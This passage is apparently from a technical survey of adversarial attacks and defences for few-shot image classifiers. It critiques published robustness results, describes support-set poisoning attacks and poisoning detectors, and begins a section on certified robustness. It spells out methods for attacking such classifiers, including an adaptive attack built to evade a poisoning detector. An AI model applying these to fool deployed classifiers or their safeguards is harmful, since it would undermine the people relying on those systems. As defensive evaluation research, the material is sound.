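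An attacker can avoid the problem by switching to the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, which compares class scores directly instead of converting them to probabilities. Here it would use the difference between the two squared distances, whose gradient still points towards prototype B.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They also listed warning signs of masking that can show up in published results. For example, one-step attacks may do more damage than iterative ones, attacks without access to the network may do more damage than attacks with access, or accuracy may stay above zero however large the budget becomes.

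### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. If a step in the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker can run that step as usual but compute the gradient through a smooth approximation of it. One attack on DefenseGAN does this by treating the cleaned image as if it were the original. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them.

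*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) combines both techniques against a system that learns to detect abnormal images from a few examples. At 8/255, the adaptive attack usually lowered the system's scores by 5 to 10 points more than 20-step PGD did. The chance that the system ranked an abnormal image above a normal one fell to 67.1%, 62.5% and 55.4% on three datasets, against 50% for guessing. But on one of the datasets the adaptive attack was slightly weaker than PGD, so it is safest to run both.

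Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for such tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the checklist's recommendations include using adaptive attacks, using several kinds of attack, and checking that each attack has converged. However, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried to test them adaptively.

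### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make testing less dependent on the tester's choices. It is now the standard test for RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all of them:

- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, which adjusts its own step size as it runs.
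- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses a class boundary.
- Square, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

In its basic form, the scale-free loss of the second attack is based on the ratio

(true class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

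Suppose the ProtoNet example has a third prototype at a squared distance of 10 from the query, and each class's score is minus its squared distance. The ratio is 3.40/5.32, or 0.64. Multiplying the features by 10 multiplies both numbers by 100, which leaves the ratio at 0.64, so the scaling that defeated FGSM has no effect on this attack.

*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had in all but one case, often by more than ten points. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that gradient masking is unlikely to inflate AutoAttack results, because Square, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, doesn't need gradients.

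But AutoAttack is not an adaptive attack. It attacks whichever network the tester gives it, and if that network lacks the defence, the result is weak evidence of the defended classifier's robustness. This is probably why AutoAttack did less damage than PGD to Nayak and colleagues' frequency filter.

### What a full test of a few-shot defence would include

A query attack must compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, through the fitted head, any purifier and the backbone. Attacking the 64-class output layer from the earlier training instead would push queries across boundaries that the new task doesn't use. The head's weights stay fixed during the attack if it is fitted only to clean supports. If the method also learns from the queries, perturbing a query changes the classifier too, and the attack must account for that change.

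The tester should also try several losses and many random starting points, and count a query as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly in every run. Extra runs then cannot raise the measured accuracy. Perturbations computed on a different network, and gradient-free attacks such as Square, provide a separate check. If either lowers accuracy more than PGD does, PGD is failing to find some perturbations that fool the classifier.

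Finally, the tester should raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey. All the queries then look identical, so a classifier for a 5-way task with the same number of queries per class gets at most 20% right. A competent attack should push accuracy below 20% at a much smaller budget. If accuracy stays high at very large budgets, the attack is failing.

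Published tests of few-shot defences include only some of these checks, but enough to show which results are more believable.

### ADML's first test

Yin and colleagues tested ADML only with FGSM, the attack they had used to train it. Its robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet was 57.03% in that test, but only 18.49% when Goldblum and colleagues reimplemented it and tested it with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

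The stronger attack accounts for only part of the drop of almost 39 points. The second attack may also have had four times the budget, and the models differed. The original model labelled 59.38% of clean queries correctly with five shots and 48.00% with one, compared with 47.75% and 26.68% for the reimplementation.

Duan and colleagues' retrained ADML allows a closer comparison because its natural accuracy, 56.02%, was near the original's. It scored 35.90% under 10-step PGD with ε set to 2. If both teams used the same pixel scale, switching from FGSM to PGD would account for about 21 points, or just over half of the drop. This estimate is rough because the two versions may also have differed in training.

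Label leaking, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), could explain why FGSM was so ineffective. FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation can contain a clue to that label, which a network trained on FGSM images can learn to use. A larger perturbation makes the clue easier to detect. This would explain why ADML's accuracy on 5-shot CIFAR-100 was 6.5 points higher at ε = 2 than at ε = 0.2. Accuracy was also higher at ε = 2 on 1-shot CIFAR-100 and 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, but those gaps are small enough to be sampling error.

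### Adversarial querying under other attacks

Goldblum and colleagues tested AQ much more thoroughly. They compared two versions of R2-D2 on 5-shot tasks, one trained with AQ and one using robust transfer:

| Attack | Mini-ImageNet, AQ | Mini-ImageNet, transfer | CIFAR-FS, AQ | CIFAR-FS, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD, one start | 31.52% | 25.33% | 44.80% | 33.33% |
| 20-step PGD, 20 restarts | 30.31% | 19.75% | 46.57% | 33.17% |
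| MI-FGSM | 31.87% | 24.01% | 53.46% | 38.28% |
| DeepFool, two iterations | 14.45% | 0.42% | 14.45% | 1.41% |
| Perturbations from another network | not reported | not reported | 59.68% | 42.02% |

MI-FGSM applies FGSM repeatedly and carries part of each step's direction into the next. DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest class boundary, with no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

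The Mini-ImageNet results support AQ. Neither restarts nor MI-FGSM did much more damage than a single run of PGD, so a single run seems to find most of the perturbations these attacks can find.

On CIFAR-FS, AQ's accuracy rose by 1.8 points with 20 restarts. This cannot happen with the same model and queries if the original run is one of the 20. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since Goldblum and colleagues put the standard error of each figure at no more than 0.13 points. They may have tested a different trained copy of the model, or one of the figures may be wrong. A different copy would fit with the MI-FGSM figure, which is nearly nine points above the PGD figure. The CIFAR-FS results therefore do not confirm that AQ withstands restarts.

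The DeepFool results are weak evidence of robustness. The attack has no limit on perturbation size and should eventually fool any classifier, but Goldblum and colleagues stopped it after two iterations. Even undefended R2-D2 kept 7.91% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, although PGD reduces it to 0.00% with perturbations limited to 8/255. The reported accuracy of AQ under DeepFool is 14.45% on both datasets, which suggests a copying error.

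The transfer attack gives no sign of gradient masking. Perturbations computed on an adversarially trained ResNet-12 left AQ with 59.68% accuracy, about 15 points more than direct PGD did. If AQ masked its gradients, the transferred perturbations might have lowered accuracy more than direct PGD. Goldblum and colleagues did not use gradient-free attacks, because earlier work had found gradient attacks more effective. That is usually true, but it may not hold for a defence that masks its gradients.

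### What happens at larger budgets

Dong and colleagues raised the budget to 16/255 against AQ, R-MAML and their own 2022 robust-transfer method. Two years later, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues tested R-MAML and the 2022 method with AutoAttack at budgets up to 12/255. The results for 5-shot Mini-ImageNet with a ResNet-12 were:

| Budget | AQ, PGD | R-MAML, PGD | R-MAML, AutoAttack | 2022 method, PGD | 2022 method, AutoAttack |
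|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 48.51% | 54.53% | 47.21% | 57.12% | 52.63% |
| 8/255 | 30.80% | 45.78% | 36.12% | 50.71% | 47.59% |
| 12/255 | 15.42% | 41.75% | 32.75% | 47.39% | 40.92% |
| 16/255 | 8.13% | 38.25% | not reported | 42.43% | not reported |

Dong and colleagues concluded from the PGD figures that meta-learning methods overfit to the training classes and therefore cannot withstand stronger attacks. AQ's results fit this explanation, since it kept only 26% of its robust accuracy when the attack grew from 8/255 to 16/255. R-MAML's results do not fit, because it also trains on sampled tasks but kept 84%, the same share as the 2022 method.

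Another possibility is that PGD works against AQ but partly fails against the other two. AQ's accuracy falls steadily towards zero, as it should when the attack's budget grows. For R-MAML and the 2022 method, the fall slows after 8/255, even though they still label around 40% of the queries correctly and Dong and colleagues trained their own method only at 8/255. The attack's settings may be part of the reason. With steps of 2/255, PGD needs 16 of its 20 steps to move a pixel from one end of a 16/255 budget to the other, compared with eight steps at 8/255. At the larger budget, it therefore has fewer steps left to correct a pixel that it first moved in the wrong direction.

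The AutoAttack results support this suspicion for the 2022 method. When the perturbation budget rose from 8/255 to 12/255, the method's accuracy fell by 6.7 points under AutoAttack but only 3.3 under PGD. PGD therefore missed more adversarial perturbations at the larger budget, and the method looked stable partly because PGD is the weaker attack.

Even under AutoAttack, the 2022 method loses accuracy slowly compared with ordinary classifiers as the perturbation budget grows. On CIFAR-FS, it lost only 3.5 points between 8/255 and 12/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack accuracy for networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size, with the noisy one-step attack of de Jorge and colleagues. Their accuracy was 44.43% at 8/255, 30.32% at 12/255, 19.06% at 16/255 and 6.78% at 32/255, so they lost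 14 points between the first two budgets. These networks probably had the advantage of being trained at each test budget, since another method in the same comparison collapsed from 43.17% to 0.00% between 8/255 and 12/255, as can happen with one-step training.

Some of that gap is expected because choosing among five classes is easier than choosing among ten. The rest could reflect real robustness or perturbations that AutoAttack also missed. Rerunning the existing attacks at 32/255 and 64/255 would help distinguish these two explanations.

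### Warning signs in R-MAML's results

In Dong and colleagues' 2022 tests on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, FGSM lowered the accuracy of R-MAML with a ResNet-12 more than PGD did. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of the signs of gradient masking. The gap is only one point, but each figure has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. FGSM also did more damage to a four-layer network on 1-shot tasks, where accuracy was 25.12% under FGSM and 25.69% under PGD.

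The loss used in the attack also made a surprising difference. On 1-shot tasks with a ResNet-12, R-MAML scored 27.46% under PGD with the usual loss but 33.47% under a 30-step attack with the CW loss. In the same setting, the CW attack was slightly stronger than PGD against AQ and the 2022 method. On R-MAML, the CW attack must have missed many perturbations that PGD found.

AutoAttack lowered R-MAML's accuracy more than any other method's. With a four-layer network on CIFAR-FS, its accuracy fell from 32.66% under PGD to 19.25% with five shots, and from 27.61% to 15.39% with one. Both AutoAttack figures are below the 20% that always choosing the same class would score. In the same five-shot test, AQ and the 2022 method each lost less than three points.

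These results suggest that R-MAML may mask gradients, but they do not prove it. The 2024 paper repeats the natural, PGD and CW accuracies from 2022, so its AutoAttack figures may come from newly trained networks. Some of R-MAML's AutoAttack results are also inconsistent with each other. On 1-shot Mini-ImageNet with a ResNet-12, its accuracy was 24.14% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 but 25.08% at 10/255, even though the larger budget allows every perturbation the smaller one does.

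If R-MAML masks gradients, its loss could be one cause. *Auto-ART* cites evidence that even TRADES, which Wang and colleagues used in some versions of R-MAML, can mask gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and penalty weights. A simple check for masking would be to compute each perturbation on one copy of R-MAML and test it on another.

### The AutoAttack results

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on six methods. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 on 5-shot tasks with a ResNet-12:

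| Method | Mini-ImageNet, PGD | Mini-ImageNet, AutoAttack | CIFAR-FS, PGD | CIFAR-FS, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ | 30.80% | 25.72% | 44.01% | 41.56% |
| R-MAML | 45.78% | 36.12% | 34.77% | 27.77% |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash's robust transfer | 47.85% | 45.23% | 46.16% | 43.19% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 50.83% | 46.50% | 53.90% | 50.64% |
| 2022 method | 50.71% | 47.59% | 52.66% | 50.91% |
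| RESISTANCE | 53.84% | 50.52% | 61.61% | 58.76% |

The five methods other than R-MAML each lost about two to five points, so 20-step PGD at 8/255 gave a fairly good estimate of their accuracy under AutoAttack. The ranking barely changed, though the 2022 method overtook Li and colleagues' method.

AQ does worse under AutoAttack with fewer shots or in a new image domain. It scored 17.81% on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, and 14.20% when Dong, Koniusz and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-FS and tested it on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet. Always predicting the same class would score higher in both settings.

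The third row of the table bears on the dispute over robust transfer. Subramanya and Pirsiavash's own ResNet-12 with a linear head scored 35.29% under PGD on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet. When Dong, Koniusz and colleagues reran the method, it scored 47.85% under PGD and 45.23% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. The AutoAttack score is about ten points above the original PGD score, so a weak PGD attack cannot fully explain the high figures that Dong's group reports. The remaining possibilities are that the group trains better networks, uses a better head, or runs PGD and AutoAttack tests that share a fault.

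The paper does not rule out such a fault. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues state that they used adaptive attacks but do not describe how they adapted them to each method. AutoAttack's targeted attacks normally try nine wrong classes per image, but a 5-way task has only four, so they need an adjustment that the paper doesn't explain.

A few of the figures also look odd. The team compared PGD, CW and AutoAttack in 72 combinations of method, network, dataset and number of shots, and AutoAttack did less damage than CW in four of them. Two of the gaps are at most 0.3 points and could be sampling error. The other two involve R-MAML on FC100, a harder benchmark whose images also come from CIFAR-100. In one, R-MAML scored 15.91% under CW, 17.67% under PGD and 18.75% under AutoAttack. These exceptions are too few to cast doubt on the whole comparison, but they make R-MAML's figures harder to trust.

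Dong, Koniusz and colleagues also used AutoAttack to test whether one-step training is safe at 8/255 on Mini-ImageNet. They retrained three methods with three kinds of one-step attack, and none collapsed. With a random-start FGSM, R-MAML's accuracy under AutoAttack on 5-shot tasks fell only from 36.12% to 34.48%, while its training time fell from 15.6 hours to 4.8. The 2022 method's accuracy fell a little more, from 47.59% to 43.24%.

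A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no independent re-evaluation of ADML, AQ, R-MAML, the 2022 method or RESISTANCE. The most complete AutoAttack comparison therefore comes from a team that developed two of the six methods compared.

### Attacks in newer papers

Recent work on related few-shot problems often uses AutoAttack. For example, *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains with PGD on 16 images per class, then tests with standard AutoAttack on 11 datasets. But some papers on few-shot defences still report high robustness under one-step attacks.

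Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *ANROT-HELANet*, report resilience to adversarial perturbations up to ε = 0.30. Their network represents each class as a probability distribution over features instead of a single prototype. It compares distributions by the Hellinger distance, D, defined by

D² = 1 − ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) dz

where p and q are the two distributions. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Lee, Dam and colleagues train the network on FGSM perturbations and on images with random noise.

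On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, they report these accuracies under FGSM:

| ε | With adversarial training | Without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 0.10 | 78.0% | 50.5% |
| 0.20 | 70.3% | 37.5% |
| 0.30 | 66.0% | 35.6% |

These results would be extraordinary if ε were a pixel budget on a scale from 0 to 1. At a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, even the network without adversarial training kept its full clean accuracy of 88.1%, whereas undefended ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet all fell to 0.00% under PGD at only 8/255. With a budget of 0.30, an attacker could turn every pixel value between 0.2 and 0.8 mid-grey and bring all the others to within 0.2 of it. Little of most photographs would remain, yet the defended network is reported to label two thirds of images correctly at this budget.

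The likely explanation is that the attack is weak or that ε measures something other than pixel changes. Lee, Dam and colleagues' formula applies FGSM to feature maps inside a network with attention layers, not to the pixels. A change of 0.30 in a feature may be large or small depending on that feature's scale, so their ε cannot be compared with the limits on pixel changes in other papers.

The Hellinger distance could also mask gradients, because it becomes flat as it nears its upper limit of 1. Lee, Dam and colleagues see this limit as an advantage because it prevents very large gradients in training. For two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, D² is 1 − exp(−d²/8), where d² is the sum of the squared differences between their means, measured in standard deviations. If 640 features each differ by 1.2 standard deviations, the exponential is e⁻¹¹⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to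 zero. The gradient then vanishes, as it did in the ProtoNet with enlarged features. Whether this happens in ANROT-HELANet depends on how far apart its class distributions are. An attack on the exponent, −d²/8, would avoid the problem.

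## What happens when the attacker alters the labelled examples?

An attacker who poisons the support set does not have to change the queries. The user fits the head to the altered images, so every later query goes through the damaged classifier. The altered images keep their correct labels and can look normal, so someone checking the support set may find nothing wrong.

### How far one image moves a prototype

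If each class in the ProtoNet example with prototypes at (1, 1) and (4, 5) now has five support images, an attacker who shifts the features of one image moves that class's prototype by a fifth of the shift.

Suppose the attacker alters one support image of class A so that its features move 5 units directly away from B. Prototype A moves one unit, from (1, 1) to (0.4, 0.2), and the boundary moves half a unit towards A. The clean query at (2.2, 2.8) now has a squared distance of 10.00 to A and 8.08 to B, so the classifier labels it B. It also mislabels every other query of class A in the half-unit strip that the boundary crossed.

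Poisoning one image in five takes a much larger change in the features than a query attack, which needs to shift this query by only 0.34 units. In a 1-shot task, the prototype moves as far as its only image does.

Averaging can also protect against a simpler attack, feature collision, which targets a single test image. *FCert* (2024) describes the version by Shafahi and colleagues. The attacker picks a support image x that has the label the test image should wrongly receive, and minimises

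‖f(x + δ) − f(x_test)‖ + λ‖δ‖

where f is the backbone and λ controls how much weight goes to keeping the perturbation small. The support image still looks like its own class, but its features nearly match those of the test image. According to *FCert*, a classifier fitted to such a support set is very likely to give the test image the attacker's label.

With prototypes, the attack's success depends on the number of shots. Suppose a support image of class B has features (4, 5), and the attacker moves them onto the query at (2.2, 2.8). In a 1-shot task, prototype B lands on the query and the attack succeeds. With five shots, prototype B moves only a fifth of the way there. Its squared distance to the query falls from 8.08 to 5.17, and the classifier still chooses A, whose squared distance is 4.68.

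### Why training on attacked queries gives no direct protection

AQ always fits the head to clean support examples, so it never trains on tasks in which the attacker has moved a prototype, and therefore does not directly train the model to resist poisoning.

Adversarial training may help indirectly, because the same backbone computes the features of supports and queries. If no perturbation within the budget can move an image's features by more than s, poisoning k of a class's K support images can move its prototype by at most ks/K. Adversarial training that reduces s should therefore limit attacks on both supports and queries. The experiments described below attacked networks trained without adversarial examples, so they do not show how large this benefit would be.

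Goldblum and colleagues found no benefit from also perturbing the supports during AQ training, but they were measuring robustness to query attacks. Their result does not show whether such training would help against poisoning.

### Attacks on a whole task

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, extended poisoning from one test image to all the queries of a task, or all the queries of one class. Their attacker knows the network's weights and how it learns a task, and tries to alter as few support images as possible. Since the attacker does not have the future queries, the clean support images take their place:

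maximise over S′ the sum, over clean support images (x, y), of L(A(θ, S′); x, y)

Here S′ is the altered support set, and A(θ, S′) is the model fitted to it. The attacker measures this model's loss on the original images.

Xu and colleagues report that this attack easily broke few-shot learners. They tested MAML, ProtoNet and SNAIL, a network that receives the labelled images as a sequence followed by the query. They also found that altering only the images of one class, such as dogs, could damage the recognition of another, such as cats. In a ProtoNet, moving the dog prototype in among the cats is enough to do this.

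Oldewage and colleagues introduced a similar attack, adversarial support poisoning (ASP), in 2021, and published the experiments described here in 2022. ASP measures the loss on a seed query set, which contains extra labelled images of the task's classes:

maximise over δ the average, over seed queries (x, y), of L(A(θ, S + δ); x, y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

PGD searches for δ by backpropagating through the fitting step to the pixels of all the poisoned images at once. In a 5-shot ProtoNet, each support feature receives a fifth of the gradient at its prototype, but this does not slow the attack because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. All the poisoned images of one class receive the same gradient at their features, so their shifts tend to add up instead of cancelling.

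The attacker optimised the poisoned support set on the seed queries, so low accuracy on them could be overfitting. Oldewage and colleagues therefore tested each poisoned support set on up to 50 further query sets that shared no images with the seed set.

They compared ASP with a baseline called the swap attack. The attacker first runs a query attack against a classifier fitted to clean supports, then inserts the altered query images into the support set under their correct labels. If the features of a class A image have moved towards class B, adding that image to the support set moves A's prototype towards B. The swap attack needs less computation than ASP because the gradient passes only through the classifier that has already been fitted. However, it optimises each image to be misclassified, not to make the classifier mislabel other images.

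### When the attacker knows the model

The main experiments used Simple CNAPs, which has a ProtoNet head and a ResNet-18 backbone. A second network uses the support set to compute the scale and shift that FiLM layers apply to the backbone's feature maps. Poisoned supports can therefore distort the features of every query as well as the prototypes.

Oldewage and colleagues tested it on Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets with support sets of up to 500 images. They poisoned 20% of the shots in every class with ε = 0.05, which on their scale is 5% of the full pixel range, or about 13/255. These are some of the accuracies:

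| Dataset | Clean supports | ASP, seed queries | ASP, unseen queries | Swap, unseen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

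Averaged over all ten reported datasets, accuracy on unseen queries was 65.3% with clean supports, 51.2% under the swap attack and 21.3% under ASP. ASP overfits to its seed queries, on which accuracy averaged 11.7%, but most of the damage carries over to new queries. The attack was least effective on sketches and digits, much as query attacks were on Omniglot characters.

Poisoning one image in five was enough for the attack to succeed, even though it moves a prototype by only a fifth of the average shift. This suggests that small pixel changes can move an ordinary backbone's features very far.

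### When the model is secret

An attacker who cannot see the target model has to compute the perturbations on a substitute. Oldewage and colleagues used one version of Simple CNAPs as the substitute and tested the poisoned supports on two others. One was the same ResNet-18 with its FiLM layers switched off. The other was a second ResNet-18 trained on the same data under similar conditions, also without FiLM. These are the results on CIFAR-100 with ε = 0.3:

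| Target | Supports poisoned | Clean | ASP | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The substitute itself | All | 54.2% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| The substitute itself | Half | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Same backbone, no FiLM | All | 50.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Same backbone, no FiLM | Half | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| Second backbone | All | 39.1% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| Second backbone | Half | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

ASP has no clear advantage over the swap attack when the target model differs from the substitute model. With half of the support examples poisoned, just switching off the FiLM layers raised accuracy under ASP from 3.6% to 32.7%. The perturbations seem to depend on details of the network the attacker used to compute them.

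These budgets are also much larger than the one in the first experiment. On the same pixel scale, ε = 0.3 is about 77/255, almost ten times the usual 8/255. Changes of this size would be visible in many photographs, although Oldewage and colleagues call them mostly imperceptible.

On ImageNet with ε = 0.1, ASP did less damage than the simpler swap attack. ASP lowered the second backbone's accuracy from 45.7% to 41.8%, while the swap attack lowered it to 35.7%. The swap results need repeating, however, because attacks usually do the most damage to the network they were computed on. This attack was computed on the substitute but lowered its accuracy by only 3.2 points, compared with 10 points for the second backbone and 17 for the first backbone with FiLM switched on.

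Secrecy therefore removes most of the more sophisticated attack's advantage, but poisoning can still do harm. If the attacker controls every support image and can make large changes, accuracy still falls to about 10% on an unseen backbone. The number of images the attacker controls matters more. When a variant of ASP poisoned only 20% of the supports at ε = 0.3, the second backbone's accuracy fell from 55.1% to 51.7%, and the swap attack lowered it to 48.4%.

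A defender with a secret model should also limit access to its predictions. Oldewage and colleagues let the attacker label the support images with the target's own predictions before giving them to the substitute, which brings the two models' decision boundaries closer together. ASP then lowered the second backbone's accuracy by 56% (from 43.9% to 19.2%), compared with 28% without the predictions. The swap attack improved by nearly as much. Two other attempts to improve transfer, starting ASP from a query attack and randomly switching off FiLM layers while computing the perturbations, made little difference.

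All of these networks were ResNet-18s trained in similar ways. Attacks made using a substitute with a different architecture might transfer even less well, while attacks optimised against several substitutes at once might transfer better.

### Training on poisoned supports

A defender could include poisoned support sets in training. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner proposed a form of adversarial training for this purpose in *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, the 2021 workshop paper that introduced ASP. The abstract reports that the training significantly improves robustness to both poisoning and query attacks, but it gives no accuracies and does not describe the method. The 2022 paper does not list this defence among its contributions, so the claim is weak evidence that such training works.

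The natural objective would mirror AQ:

minimise over θ the average, over sampled tasks, of max L(A(θ, S + δ); clean queries)

where the maximum runs over perturbations of the support images. Of the methods tested against query attacks, ADML comes closest to this, because one of its two updates adapts to attacked supports and computes the loss on clean queries. But ADML perturbs the supports to raise the loss on those same images. A poisoner would perturb them to raise the loss on later queries, which can call for a different perturbation.

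Training against real poisoning would also take more computation than AQ, which can keep the fitted head fixed while PGD runs. When PGD perturbs the supports, every step changes the head, so the trainer has to refit it and differentiate through the fitting each time. To protect against both attacks, the training would need to perturb both supports and queries.

### Detecting a poisoned support set

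A defender could try to detect poisoned images instead of making the classifier withstand them. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2020) proposed a detector for attacks that alter all the support images of one class. The attacker draws new queries and new companion classes at every step, so the poisoned images work in any task that includes the target class.

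A defender cannot detect poisoning by holding out one support image and checking whether the classifier labels it correctly from the other four, because poisoned images resemble each other more than clean ones do. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) ran this check on ProtoNet with Mini-ImageNet in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*. The classifier correctly labelled 67.9% of held-out clean images and 99.9% of held-out images poisoned with PGD at 12/255. The attack had evidently moved all five images of a class to the same wrong region of feature space.

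The detector looks for a change in this similarity when it filters the images. For each class, it takes these steps:

1. Hold out one support image at random.
2. Compute the class scores of the held-out image, using the remaining support images.
3. Filter the remaining images, leave the held-out one unfiltered, and compute its scores again.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

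Suppose a ProtoNet's score is minus the squared distance between the held-out image's features and the average features of the other four images. A clean held-out image has features (1, 2), the other four average (1, 1), and the filter moves that average slightly, to (1.1, 1). The score changes from −1 to −1.01, a difference of 0.01. Now suppose the attacker has moved the whole class, so the held-out image is at (6, 2) and the other four average (6, 1). If the filter removes most of the perturbation and moves their average back to (2, 1), the score changes from −1 to −17, a difference of 16.

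The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only to reproduce pixels was poor at detecting altered examples, so Tan and colleagues also trained theirs to preserve the features that the few-shot backbone computes. They trained it on clean images of the training classes, and it still worked on new classes.

The 2021 paper compares five filters on three few-shot learners, two datasets and two attacks. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a poisoned support set gets a higher score than a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The table gives each filter's range over the 12 combinations at the strongest attack settings:

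| Filter | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-preserving autoencoder | 0.942 | 0.999 |
| 2×2 median filter | 0.899 | 0.998 |
| Total variation minimisation (smooth reconstruction from a sample of pixels) | 0.520 | 0.999 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 0.057 | 0.999 |
| Random noise | 0.007 | 0.998 |

The autoencoder was reliable throughout, and the median filter, which needs no training, was almost as good. An AUROC near zero means that clean sets nearly always scored higher than poisoned ones. Reversing the alarm rule would then detect poisoned sets very well, but the defender would have to know in advance to reverse it.

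Even a good detector may raise many false alarms. Tan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from clean support sets, for example so that 5% of them trigger an alarm. If the user checks all five classes of a 5-way task and the errors are independent, about 23% of clean tasks will trigger at least one alarm. With an AUROC of 0.999, the defender could choose a threshold that flags far fewer clean sets and still catch most attacks.

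The detector does worse when the attacker alters only one of the five images. One time in five, the altered image is held out, so the filter is not applied to it. Tan and colleagues suggest averaging the score over several splits. They also found that altering only one image made the attack much less successful, although ASP's results with 20% of the shots poisoned suggest that better-coordinated attacks could succeed more often. The method cannot protect a 1-shot class, because holding out the only image leaves nothing to compare it with.

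### An attacker who knows about the detector

Neither paper reports an attack aimed at the detector. In both, the attacker has full access to the few-shot classifier but tries only to make it mislabel queries, with no penalty for a high detection score. The AUROC figures therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the detector or ignore it.

An adaptive attack would be straightforward to build. The attacker could maximise

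L(A(θ, S + δ); queries) − λU

where U is the detection score and λ sets how much weight goes to avoiding an alarm. The autoencoder is a neural network, so the gradient of U can pass through it to the pixels. The attack would look for support images whose features stay wrong after filtering, which is the same weakness that attackers exploit in defences that clean queries. It might have to accept less damage to stay below the threshold, and measuring that trade-off would show how much protection the detector offers.

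The attacks in these tests may not have been strong either. PGD used a step size of 0.05, while the largest budget was 12/255, or about 0.047. If both are on a scale from 0 to 1, each step was larger than the largest budget and more than four times the smallest, 3/255. The attack could then make only coarse changes to each pixel. It still fooled the classifiers, but a finer search might have found perturbations that also left less for the filter to remove.

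## Can a few-shot classifier be proved robust?

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a classifier's prediction for a given query. This includes attacks not yet invented, whereas a prediction that withstands PGD and AutoAttack might still change under a stronger attack. Certified accuracy is the share of queries that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for the stated limits. No attack within those limits can reduce accuracy below this figure.

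Some robustness certificates for few-shot classifiers cover attacks on the queries, and others cover poisoning of the supports. The two kinds are based on different ideas, and no published certificate covers an attacker who alters both.

### Why the distance to the boundary is not enough

In the ProtoNet example with prototypes at (1, 1) and (4, 5), the query was 0.34 units from the boundary, so an attack that moves its features by less than that must fail. This alone does not guarantee robustness to pixel changes because, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) points out, an unconstrained network can turn an arbitrarily small change in the image into an arbitrarily large change in the features. A certificate therefore requires a number L such that an image perturbation of Euclidean length r moves the features by at most Lr.

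Randomised smoothing provides such a number. In its usual form, it adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network predicts most often. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the method works with any classifier because it uses only the network's outputs.

### Averaging the features over noise

Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, adapted smoothing to ProtoNet by averaging features instead of counting predicted classes. They scale every feature vector f(x) to length 1 and replace it with

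g(x) = the average of f(x + η) over Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ per pixel value

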